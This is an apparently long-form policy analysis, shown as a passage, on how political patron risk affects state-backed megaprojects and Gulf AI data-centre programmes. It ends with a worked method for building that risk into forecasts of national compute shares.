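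Brazil's mayoral elections allow a cleaner comparison. Towns where a new party barely won should closely resemble towns where it barely lost, so a narrow result changes who holds power largely by chance, rather like a ruler's sudden death. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, found that new parties replaced staff across municipal services, from managers down. Test scores in the towns' own schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of party, which would move an average pupil down two or three places in a hundred.

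Toral's *Turnover*, which also compares Brazilian towns after close elections, found that losing governments start reshuffling staff and disrupting services before they leave office. A researcher who measures only from the handover would miss this damage or blame the new mayor for it. None of these studies of mayors and city chiefs tracked which individual projects a new leader finished.

### Base rates for megaprojects

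The most widely quoted figures for very large projects come from Flyvbjerg. He reports that nine in ten megaprojects cost more than planned, that overruns of up to 50 percent are common, and that the record has not improved over seventy years. About one in ten finishes on time, and about one in ten delivers the promised benefits. Multiplying the three success rates gives one project in a thousand that succeeds on budget, time and benefits.

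That multiplication is the weakest step, because it is valid only if the three targets are unrelated. Delay raises costs, so projects that meet one target are probably more likely to meet the others. In the extreme case, the same tenth of projects would meet all three. The true share therefore lies between one in a thousand and one in ten, and Flyvbjerg's figures can't narrow it further.

The size of a cost overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a government approves a railway at 10 billion, signs the contracts at 13 billion and ends up paying 14 billion. The overrun is 40 percent measured from approval, as Flyvbjerg prefers, but about 8 percent measured from the contracts. The 40 percent figure is the right one for judging whether the government should have approved the line, but it includes the cost of changes the government chose to make later, such as extra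 stations.

A more basic problem for studying patrons is that only finished projects have a final cost, so Flyvbjerg's overrun figures leave out abandoned ones. Williams notes that megaproject research does not examine non-completion as such. Abandoned projects are mostly missing from the cost records, though popular histories over-represent them. A forecaster can use Flyvbjerg's work to predict that a megaproject will be late and expensive, but not to estimate the chance that it will open.

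### A study that nobody has done

None of this research measures how often technology megaprojects survive when a national ruler falls or loses interest. The rate from Ghana is a poor substitute, because a latrine needs no imported turbines or foreign lenders, and presidents care little whether one is finished. Far more can go wrong with a megaproject, but far more people would also lose if it were cancelled, and it is hard to say which matters more.

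A proper study would list every such project when a government announces it, record each year whether the patron is still in power and still paying, and classify every project's outcome by the same rules. Suppose 10 percent of projects stop within five years if the patron stays and 20 percent stop if the patron leaves. A researcher would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that doubling.

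Jones and Olken found only 57 usable deaths among the world's leaders in 55 years, and many of those leaders probably left no technology megaproject behind. Adding resignations, coups and lost elections would supply more cases, but the timing of those exits may depend on conditions that also affect the projects.

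## How state-backed AI compute resembles and differs from the earlier projects

Almost every large state-backed AI data centre dates from 2025 or later, so nobody can yet say how these projects fare when a patron dies or loses interest. We can still check whether the factors that protected a plant at Jubail or doomed a railway in the Arctic also apply to data centres. The largest difference is that a data centre's share of the world's computing capacity shrinks very fast, so its patron has to keep paying to maintain that share.

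### Where the compute is in late 2026

Epoch AI tracks AI chips through customs records, which works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones. According to a Taiwanese press report on the data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States accounted for 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026. China's share is roughly 10 percent, though it has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, because many of its chips are weaker models.

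Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers evading US export controls had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China had.

The biggest sites are even more concentrated. Epoch AI counted more than 60 giant data centres running or under construction in July (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Only three of the top 60 were in China. One of China's largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

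American cloud companies own most of the world's compute, so very little of it has a patron like SABIC's or Chelomei's. Countries other than the United States and China received about 18 percent of the compute the industry has added since 2022. State-backed projects in those countries account for less than that, perhaps only a few percent, because cloud companies and private operators own much of the compute there.

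China is harder to classify because private companies buy many of the chips, but the government steers those companies towards domestic suppliers. So far, this policy has produced little compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

States have a much larger role in plans for AI compute. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts the combined target of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates at 8 to 10 GW, about a third of the world's total at the start of 2026.

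### What exists in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

President Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announces a 5 GW site, starting with 1 GW. The lead company is G42, an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser.

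The first gigawatt of the 5 GW campus, Stargate UAE, is the firmest part. G42's partners on it are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, puts the cost of this first gigawatt at $30 billion. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) gives about the same figure for the entire campus. Reuters' version is more plausible, since $30 billion for 5 GW would be $6 billion a gigawatt, far less than the chips alone would cost.

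Construction began in 2025, and the first Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026. G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start up before the end of the year, but they were still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). If they start up on time, they will equal about 0.7 percent of the capacity the world had in January.

HUMAIN, PIF's AI company, answers directly to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, according to *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026), a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS. Zalayat writes that the crown prince wants HUMAIN to control the whole chain of Saudi AI, as Aramco controls oil. In January 2026 the company was running 20 data centres and planned to pass 6 GW within a decade. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, from the Riyadh institute Rasanah, gives the goal as 6.6 GW.

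Those 20 centres can't have held many of the best chips, because Washington first approved exports of Nvidia's most advanced models to the two countries at the end of 2025, and approved only tens of thousands for each. CSIS puts HUMAIN's whole partnership with Nvidia at up to 600,000 chips. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 600,000 would use 1.2 GW, a fifth of the target, and a first batch of 50,000 would use 0.1 GW.

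HUMAIN's finances are also at an early stage. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres in the kingdom. At the Emirati price of $30 billion a gigawatt, that would buy about 80 megawatts before any borrowing. The full 6 GW would cost $180 billion, about a fifth of PIF's assets. In February HUMAIN put $3 billion into Elon Musk's company xAI. As a result, it now holds SpaceX shares, which add no capacity inside Saudi Arabia.

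| Stage | Abu Dhabi campus | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW | More than 6 GW within a decade |
| Contracted | 1 GW with OpenAI and other partners | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, an upper limit |
| Export approvals, end of 2025 | Tens of thousands of top chips for the Emirates | Tens of thousands for Saudi Arabia |
| Under construction | The 1 GW first phase | Unclear; HUMAIN says its plan is on schedule |
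| Running | None in late October; 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026 | 20 data centres in January, mostly without the newest chips |

Saudi Arabia's total includes the 1.5 GW that DataVolt plans for NEOM's port, which is separate from HUMAIN's projects. A forecaster who adds up national announcements should check for capacity counted twice.

### A country that stops buying

Chemical plants and shipyards last for decades, whereas large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. If a country stops buying chips, its share of world compute falls much faster than its existing chips wear out, because everyone else keeps buying.

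If world capacity multiplies by *g* each year, a country that buys nothing keeps 1/*g* of its original share after one year and 1/*g*² after two. If *g* is 2.5, it keeps 16 percent of that share after two years.

The 2.5 rate needs a small correction because it measures growth in new chip sales, while a country's share depends on total compute, including what buyers already had. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated the 2.5 rate from the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the country keeps 1/6.76, or about 15 percent, of its original share after two years. If it began with 2 percent of the world's compute, it would then have 0.3 percent, even with every chip still working.

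The answer also depends on how one measures compute.

| What the share measures | Growth per year | Kept after one year | Kept after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2.2× | 45% | 21% |
| Computing capacity | 2.6× | 38% | 15% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 22% | 5% |

The first rate comes from Europe 2031 and the other two come from Li. The decline is slowest when measured in power because newer chips do more work per watt, so a country can keep a respectable share of the world's gigawatts with machines that few people want to use. Running AI agents requires fast memory and fast links between chips as well as raw speed, and new chips have improved most there.

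None of these rates will last indefinitely. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in power will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, because the machines that print advanced chips are in short supply. At that rate, a country that stopped buying would still have 64 percent of its share after two years. A country that lost its patron in 2027 would therefore lose far more of its share than one that lost its patron in 2032.

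If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a country with 100 units must add 160 in the first year and 416 in the second to hold its share. Chips deliver more compute per dollar each year, but not 2.6 times more, so annual spending must rise too. A steelworks needs its patron's support most during construction, but a compute programme needs it every year unless its customers pay enough to fund the next generation of chips. South Korea's heavy industry kept its lead for years after the special loans ended, but a subsidised compute programme seems very unlikely to do the same.

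Because chips improve quickly, a pause is less wasteful. Money that a government doesn't spend in 2027 buys better chips in 2029, so a half-finished data centre without chips is a smaller loss than it might appear. But the country can't recover the computing it would have done in the meantime.

### Washington as a second patron

The Saudis could buy the foreign technology their petrochemical plants needed from American, Japanese or European firms. The Gulf's data centres need American chips, and the US government licenses the sales. This makes it a second patron, which the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh don't control.

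According to Zalayat, the Biden administration restricted sales of AI technology to the Gulf because it feared the technology would reach China, while the Trump administration encourages them, partly to keep Chinese suppliers out. An American election changed the policy even though Gulf leaders had not lost power or interest, and another election could reverse it.

Washington also attaches conditions. Zalayat writes that in 2022 American officials found that China was using technology G42 had passed to Huawei to improve its missiles, and that G42 then cut its ties with Huawei under pressure. To get Nvidia's newest chips in 2025, both countries had to keep them physically separate from any Huawei systems. The Emirates also agreed to invest in American data centres. Sergei Lebedev was in a somewhat similar position in the early 1950s, when Stalin had approved his computer but a ministry controlled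 the only supply of storage tubes.

A country refused new licences could keep using the chips it already has, but after two years it would have lost about 85 percent of its share, the same loss as if its own ruler had lost interest. The Gulf states hope that their promises to invest in the United States will dissuade later presidents from refusing licences. Zalayat puts those promises at over $3 trillion, and CSIS puts them at roughly $2.5 trillion for technology. Either sum would be a stronger deterrent if the money had already arrived.

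A second patron can also protect a project if the first loses interest. The American government wants the Gulf's electricity to serve American companies, so an Emirati ruler who lost interest in AI would have to explain this to an ally his country relies on for defence. Chinese suppliers are cheaper and ask fewer questions, but Huawei makes too few chips to replace several gigawatts of Nvidia's.

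### Tenants who can leave

OpenAI is the nearest thing Stargate UAE has to an anchor tenant, a customer that commits in advance to use most of a facility. Demand from outside the state kept Korean shipyards busy after Park's death, and The Line lacked it. A successor who cancelled a data centre with a paying tenant would give up the rent.

A company that rents computing, though, has less to lose by leaving than SABIC's partners did. Shell and Mobil each put their own money into half of a chemical plant, which they could not move. A tenant that owns its chips could move them with Washington's permission. A forecaster can therefore learn more from the length of the lease and the ownership of the chips than from the tenant's name.

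OpenAI is also less independent of Abu Dhabi than Shell was of Riyadh. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company signed a series of agreements in November 2026 with the emirate's government, investment institutions and energy companies. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining its next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they join, Abu Dhabi will in effect be paying some of its tenant's rent. That would tie OpenAI more closely to the campus but make its tenancy weaker evidence that the campus is worth building.

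A foreign company may also withdraw for non-financial reasons. Zalayat mentions Microsoft, which suspended some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military in September 2025 after international pressure over the war in Gaza. He thinks companies may hesitate to keep their most valuable models in countries where the AI industry and the intelligence services are so close, as in the Emirates, where Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both.

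The Gulf offers electricity in return, but the campus would strain even that supply. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that at full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand.

### The attacks of March 2026

On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video in which they named Stargate UAE as a potential target and claimed to show its location. Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

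Ma, an adjunct professor at New York University who writes about sovereign wealth funds, argued in Semafor in April that the Gulf's plans would survive. Only three of the region's 233 data centres had been damaged, and Amazon rerouted the work. A week after the attacks, the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund, and the Emirati government said its investment plans had not changed. Ma thinks these funds can wait out a crisis that would frighten a private investor.

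The number of buildings offers limited reassurance, because rerouting works when a company has many sites of similar size and would work much less well for a 1 GW cluster that held most of a country's AI chips. A week is also a short test of a commitment. Ma quotes PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, as saying in late March that the fund measures its returns "not in quarters, but in decades". In April, Al-Rumayyan admitted that parts of NEOM had been postponed.

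Seven weeks before the war, Zalayat wrote that the Gulf states were short of skilled people and imported experts from abroad, which exposed their AI industry to "abandonment in times of crisis". The precedent at Bandar Khomeini, where Mitsui's staff fled when Iraqi bombs fell, supports this warning, but the evidence from 2026 mostly does not. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that state-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war and kept building the Abu Dhabi campus. A running data centre also needs far fewer people than a building site, and engineers can do some of the work from another country. The warning would matter more in a long war, or if the experts' own governments ordered them home.

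The main effect so far seems to be a redesign of the campus, which neither writer foresaw. Six people told Reuters in September that the Emirates planned to finish the first phase at the original site, with some extra protection, and spread the rest around the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

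Dispersal will probably raise the cost, though Reuters couldn't establish by how much, or how long dispersal would take. But it may make the programme easier to continue after a change of patron, because each site could start earning when it opens, like the stretches of the Karakum Canal that reached one river valley after another. The programme would also be easier to stop, because a ruler who wanted to save money could leave out the last few sites without admitting he had cancelled anything.

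The war also cast doubt on one of the reasons for building the data centres. Zalayat explains that the Gulf rulers expected American companies' data centres to give Washington a stake in defending them, as oil once did. CSIS asks whether closeness to the United States caused the threat instead. Iran's choice of Amazon's buildings suggests that this closeness at least influenced which targets it attacked. Still, few observers expect the Gulf to give up. The Middle East Institute in Washington argues that AI is too central to these states' economic futures, although it concedes that the war has tightened their finances. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged in April that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of compute, but could slow data centres and disrupt the Gulf's investments in AI. A shortage of money therefore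 looks like a bigger danger to these projects than weakening commitment from the rulers.

### What stays in the ground

When a patron stops buying chips, the buildings, substations and power lines remain. They often take longer to get than the chips do, so they are worth something to the next owner. Europe 2031 points out that some closed industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland already have gigawatt-scale grid connections that data centres could use. Cyberjaya's cables and empty plots also drew data centres, although the later boom went to Johor.

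An abandoned AI campus would be easier to reuse than The Line, because a new operator could install current chips in it or a power company could sell its electricity to someone else. But each generation of chips tends to need more power and cooling per rack, so an old hall may need expensive changes, and spare power in a remote desert is worth less than spare power near a city. In a forecast, such a site counts as zero compute today, with some chance of a quick restart.

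### Edinburgh, 2024 and 2025

Britain dropped a national computing project after a change of government, then brought it back. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an "exascale" supercomputer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and promised about £800 million for it. Labour won the July 2024 election and, four weeks after taking office, shelved the machine along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a set of computers for British researchers. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without setting aside the money.

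In June 2025 the same Labour government restored the project with up to £750 million, about 6 percent less than the original sum, without an intervening election or the return to power of any minister's rival. The university still had its supercomputing centre and the staff who ran the existing national machine, and it had already spent £31 million on a building for the new one.

The timing of the cancellation fits the idea that successors cancel early, while they can still blame the previous government. The reversal fits the argument about credit. In January 2025 Labour had published its own AI plan, which promised to increase the country's public AI computing twentyfold, and the machine the Conservatives had promised could now help Labour meet that goal. But the ministers' explanation, a shortage of money, may also be true, since they restored the project in a multi-year spending review,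 when they had new budgets to allocate.

The interruption lasted ten months. World capacity grows about 2.2-fold in that time at the current rate, so a machine of fixed design would have lost more than half its share of world compute before anyone switched it on. The delay did Britain less harm than that, because it could choose newer chips and because scientists wanted the machine for climate models and other simulations as well as for AI. The project was also small by current standards, at £750 million (about $1 billion), a thirtieth of what the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should cost.

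## How to put patron risk into a forecast of compute shares

When the British government chose Edinburgh for its new supercomputer in October 2023, the law required an election by January 2025. A forecaster could have allowed for the chance that a new government would cancel the project. Forecasters can do the same for a data-centre programme that depends on a king or a ministry, in four steps.

1. List the programme's capacity by stage: under construction, with power secured, or only announced.
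2. Multiply each stage by a completion rate, the share that the builders would finish by the forecast date if the patron stayed in power, stayed interested and could still pay.
3. For each of the three shocks (loss of power, shift of attention and loss of means), estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Then estimate the fraction of capacity it would cost. Multiply each hazard by its fraction and add the results to get the expected yearly loss.
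4. Take off that loss once for each year until the forecast date, and divide what remains by the forecast world total.

The expected capacity after *n* years is *C* × *r* × (1 − *L*)ⁿ, where *C* is the listed capacity, *r* the average completion rate and *L* the yearly loss rate.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose a government has announced 5 GW, and its builders would finish 60 percent of that, or 3 GW, within five years if nothing happened to the patron. Each year there is a 4 percent chance of a change of leader, which would halve the capacity, and a 10 percent chance that the patron turns to something else, which would cut it by 40 percent. The expected losses are 2 percent and 4 percent a year, or 6 percent together. After five years, 0.94⁵, or 73 percent, of the 3 GW remains, so the forecast is 2.2 GW.

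This estimate leaves out loss of means. Adding an 8 percent yearly chance of a shortage that removes a quarter of the capacity would raise the expected yearly loss to 8 percent and lower the forecast to 2.0 GW. But a ruler who runs short of money also has to drop some priorities, as happened at NEOM, so it is easy to count the same event twice.

The completion rate can cause double counting too. Records of stalled projects, such as those from Ghana, include some that stopped because a patron left or lost interest. A forecaster who takes a completion rate from such records and then applies the hazards subtracts those projects twice.

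The 2.2 GW average combines two quite different outcomes. There is about a 48 percent chance that neither shock occurs within five years, in which case the country has 3 GW. If at least one shock occurs, it has about 1.5 GW on average.

### Which input matters most

The table shows the forecast in gigawatts after halving or doubling one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Halved | Doubled |
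|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 60% | 1.1 | 3.7 (at the maximum of 100%) |
| Yearly chance of a leader change | 4% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Yearly chance of a shift of attention | 10% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Years until the forecast date | 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Halving the fraction lost has the same effect as halving the hazard, because the two enter the forecast only as a product. The completion rate has by far the largest effect, so a forecaster should spend more time on construction constraints such as substations than on leadership politics.

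Most of the evidence on data-centre completion comes from private projects. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate found no sign of construction on up to 11 GW of capacity due that year (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Building typically takes 12 to 18 months, so much of that capacity was already likely to be late. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that only a third of projects in the pipeline were under active development and that many of the others would never be built.

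The research firm SemiAnalysis objects that Sightline probably tracks large, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to slip. It also says nearly all the delayed capacity was at the announced stage. This is a good reason to use a separate completion rate for each stage. An illustrative programme might have 1 GW under construction, 2 GW with power secured and 2 GW only announced. Completion rates of 90, 70 and 35 percent respectively would give the 3 GW in the example. If all 5 GW were only announced, the forecast would fall from 2.2 GW to 1.3 GW.

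Outright cancellation is less common than delay. According to Latitude Media, Sightline was tracking 777 projects larger than 50 megawatts announced since January 2024 and had counted nine cancellations. Developers often announce several sites at once to see which gets permits and power first, and they may never formally cancel the others. In a forecast of shares for a given year, delay can be almost as bad as cancellation, because a site that opens a year late adds nothing to the total for the year it was due.

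Turning gigawatts into a share adds more uncertainty than any of these, because forecasts of total capacity differ widely. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts just over 100 GW of new data-centre capacity in the next five years, out of more than 200 GW announced. Added to the 30 GW of AI capacity the world had in January, that makes about 130 GW, of which the example's 2.2 GW would be 1.7 percent. In the Europe 2031 scenario, the total is about 370 GW and the share would be 0.6 percent. Patron risk has a much smaller effect, lowering the example from 3.0 to 2.2 GW.

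The world total matters much less when comparing two countries, because it cancels out of the ratio of their shares. Studying the patrons is therefore more useful for forecasting whether Saudi Arabia or the Emirates will have more compute in 2031 than for forecasting either country's share of the world total.

### Age, tenure and succession

Leader change is the easiest of the three hazards to estimate, because political scientists have studied many rulers' careers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) analysed 1,473 leaders in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* and argue that supporters stay loyal because they expect later rewards, so they start to desert a ruler who seems likely to die soon. This matters most where a ruler depends on only a few supporters, since each has a lot to lose if the next ruler leaves them out.

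Their estimates suggest three adjustments.

- Age. A leader who is ten years older faces about a 10 percent higher risk of losing office by regular means, 60 percent higher by a coup or uprising, and 120 percent higher by death in office.
- Tenure. For rulers with few supporters to satisfy, the risk of removal at home falls roughly with the square root of time in office, so after nine years it is about a third of what it was after one. In broad democracies the risk stays nearly constant.
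- Illness. A chronic illness roughly quadruples the risk of removal in the year the leader dies of it. Rulers hide such illnesses, so outsiders usually learn of them late.

Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, is 41, and Mohamed bin Zayed, the Emirati president, is 65. By these estimates, Mohamed bin Zayed's yearly risk of dying in office is six or seven times as high. The ratio is rough because it comes from only 62 deaths in office, and both risks are small in any one year. King Salman's age, 90, doesn't belong in the calculation because his son is the patron of Saudi AI and would presumably succeed him, much as the succession of 1982 promoted SABIC's sponsor.

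Illness may also harm a project before the ruler leaves power. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a secure ruler can spend whatever his supporters don't demand on pet projects. As his health fails, his supporters demand more, leaving less for a megaproject. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth rose by about two percentage points as chronically ill leaders neared death, which fits a rise in spending on supporters but doesn't show that pet projects lost funding.

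Succession rules mainly affect how much capacity is lost when the leader changes. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) point out that a new autocrat often comes from the same regime as the old one. Researchers who treat every change of leader as the end of a regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance that the successor comes from the same regime and cuts 40 percent of capacity, and a 20 percent chance that the regime falls and 90 percent is lost, the average loss is the 50 percent used in the example. With a clear heir and only a 5 percent chance of collapse, the average loss is about 43 percent, so the forecast hardly changes.

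Elected governments have a higher hazard but probably a smaller loss each time power changes hands. If an election every four years brings in a new party half the time, the hazard is about 12 percent a year. If the new party cuts a sixth of the capacity, the expected loss is about 2 percent a year, the same as for the autocrat in the example.

Nobody has good data on shifts of attention, so a forecaster can start from the patron's own record. A patron who backed six flagship projects for five years each and dropped three has a drop rate of three in 30 project-years, or 10 percent a year. Leaving out projects that the patron finished quietly would overstate this rate, just as studying only famous failures would.

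Estimating the fraction lost also takes care when a shock stops chip purchases but leaves the buildings running. The country keeps all its gigawatts at first but loses most of its share of compute within two years.

### Three sites with one patron

Suppose a country has three equal sites, each with a 27 percent chance of being lost over five years. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 2 percent (0.27³). If one patron makes a single decision for all of them, that chance is 27 percent. The chance of losing none also rises, from 39 percent to 73 percent. The expected loss is 0.81 of a site in both cases, so a forecaster who reports only averages would miss the difference.

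Most real programmes fall between these extremes. If a shared shock has a 20 percent chance of ending all three sites, and each site also faces a separate risk of about 9 percent, each site has a 27 percent chance of being lost and the country has about a 20 percent chance of losing all three. Spreading the programme across three sites therefore does little to protect it from a decision at the top.

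Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the Abu Dhabi campus soon after Iran's attacks, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Redesigning it as a network of sites would make one strike less damaging, but G42 would still lead the whole programme and Sheikh Tahnoun would still control G42. The forecast can give war its own hazard rate, alongside the three shocks to the patron, and dispersal would lower only the war rate.

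Countries can share risks too. A long fall in oil prices would strain both Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, and a new American president could stop chip exports to both at once. Adding up separate Saudi and Emirati forecasts gives the right expected total for the Gulf, but treating them as independent makes a regional collapse seem far less likely than it is.

### Where the refused chips go

If a country stops buying chips while other customers are waiting, the manufacturer sells them elsewhere. This changes national shares but leaves the world total roughly unchanged, so a forecaster who subtracts the lost capacity from the country's total should not automatically subtract it from the world total too.

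Both Washington and Beijing have recently held up sales of Nvidia chips to China. Washington restricted shipments of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and only began to license a few Chinese buyers in July (Fortune, 2025). In the quarter that ended that July, Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China and about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere (NVIDIA, 2025). In early 2026, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC from H200 chips meant for China to its newer Vera Rubin chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output*, which relays the Financial Times. IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s and stopped while it waited for China to approve the imports.

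IFP estimates that the memory needed for 100,000 H200s could instead go into about 75,000 of the newer B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. A country that refuses H200s may therefore slightly increase the world's compute.

This works only if the two kinds of chip need the same input, that input is scarce, and somebody else would buy the chips made with it. IFP judges that all three conditions held for new production in 2026, but found only weak evidence that they held for chips already in stock. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s. Nvidia might be able to sell a refused batch of old chips only at a discount.

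Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China, and a shock halves China's amount. If nobody else buys the chips, the world total falls to 95 and the American share rises to 76 percent. If American companies buy them all, the total stays at 100 and the American share rises to 77 percent. China's share is about 5 percent in both cases. Displacement therefore matters a lot for the world total but little for the country that suffered the shock.

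### When a patron becomes keener

The hazards covered so far can only lower a compute forecast, but patrons also take up new projects, which is how the Gulf's AI programmes began. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies have begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at NEOM's port. Someone forecasting Saudi compute in 2022 from the plans of the time would have had no reason to include this campus.

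A forecaster can enter possible expansion by the patron as a negative loss. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the patron raises the programme's capacity by 40 percent, the expected gain is 2 percent a year. In the example, the net yearly loss falls from 6 to 4 percent and the forecast rises from 2.2 to 2.4 GW. The gain should be smaller for countries that have already announced a lot of capacity, because money and electricity limit how much more an enthusiastic ruler can add.

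### What existing forecasts leave out

Published forecasts of compute mostly extend a trend or add up plans. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extends past growth to 2030, but its data show why this is risky for national shares. China's share of performance in the dataset rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022. Extending that trend would have put China at about 60 percent in 2025, but its share that March was about 15 percent. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Limited data may explain part of the swing, according to the paper.

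Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned AI clusters up to 2030. They included smaller planned clusters with no completion date in the 2030 total and left out China for lack of information. Reading the chart as a forecast assumes a completion rate of 100 percent and no chance that a patron withdraws. Epoch AI tracks individual sites, and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s there by the end of 2028. Tracking individual sites accounts for construction stages much better than a national total does, but a projection for one site does not include the chance that its backer withdraws.

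Some researchers model other political shocks. Epoch AI has estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption of chip supplies, including one caused by a crisis over Taiwan, and has studied how losing foreign memory chips would affect Huawei. *The Compute Coalition*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, calls the American lead fragile because of grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition. None of these studies estimates the probability that a ruler will die or lose interest. This omission matters little for the United States, where no single patron decides, but it makes the announced figures for the Gulf look safer than they are.

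### Objections

Nine projects are too few to estimate a hazard rate precisely, and even Jones and Olken, who studied leaders' deaths around the world, had only 57 usable cases. But uncertainty about leader changes has a limited effect in the example, where raising the hazard from 2 to 8 percent lowers the forecast only from 2.3 to 2.0 GW. The weak evidence on shifts of attention matters more, and a forecaster should publish a range for that input.

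Leaving patron risk out of a forecast amounts to setting it at zero, which is a worse guess than an invented estimate. Critics can fairly complain of false precision when someone reports 2.2 GW without the assumptions behind it. Written estimates can also be tested. If 20 state programmes each face a 10 percent yearly chance of a shift of attention, about six shifts should occur in three years, compared with about one if the true chance is 2 percent. Researchers could tell these rates apart with three years of careful records, provided that they agree beforehand on what counts as a shift.

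Private building also has weak points, and this objection changes the calculation most. According to Moody's figures in Fortune, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed $969 billion, including $662 billion for leases that have yet to start, and they have begun issuing bonds because their cash flow no longer covers construction. Lenders, like patrons, could lose interest. A forecast can account for this by applying a yearly loss rate to private capacity as well. If the rest of the world loses 3 percent a year to credit trouble and local opposition while a Gulf programme loses 6 percent, the programme's share falls by about 15 percent over five years relative to a forecast without shocks. If only the Gulf programme faced losses, its share would fall by about 27 percent.

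### Signs to watch

A forecaster should revise the inputs after events that are hard to fake or reverse. The following signs are more useful than speeches.

- Signed power contracts and grid connections. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives the split. Up to $373 million is for substations and connections that could serve 1 GW, and up to $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. That moves up to 1 GW closer to having secure power, but only 25 megawatts closer to running.
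- Tenants' commitments. In October HUMAIN added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, of which 50 are for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer is unnamed, so outsiders can't check how long it has promised to stay. A published ten-year lease would justify a lower fraction lost.
- Budget lines and binding loans. The November loans turned just over half of a non-binding agreement from January into contracts. They also came from one arm of the state to another, so they show that the patron still wants the project, not that outsiders think it will pay.
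- The search for outside money. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares to the public while the kingdom reins in spending. Success would make the company less dependent on the patron. A postponed sale would be a reason to raise the hazard for loss of means.
- Dated targets. If officials keep the total but cut what is due by a particular year, as NEOM's planners did, the completion rate for that year should fall at once.
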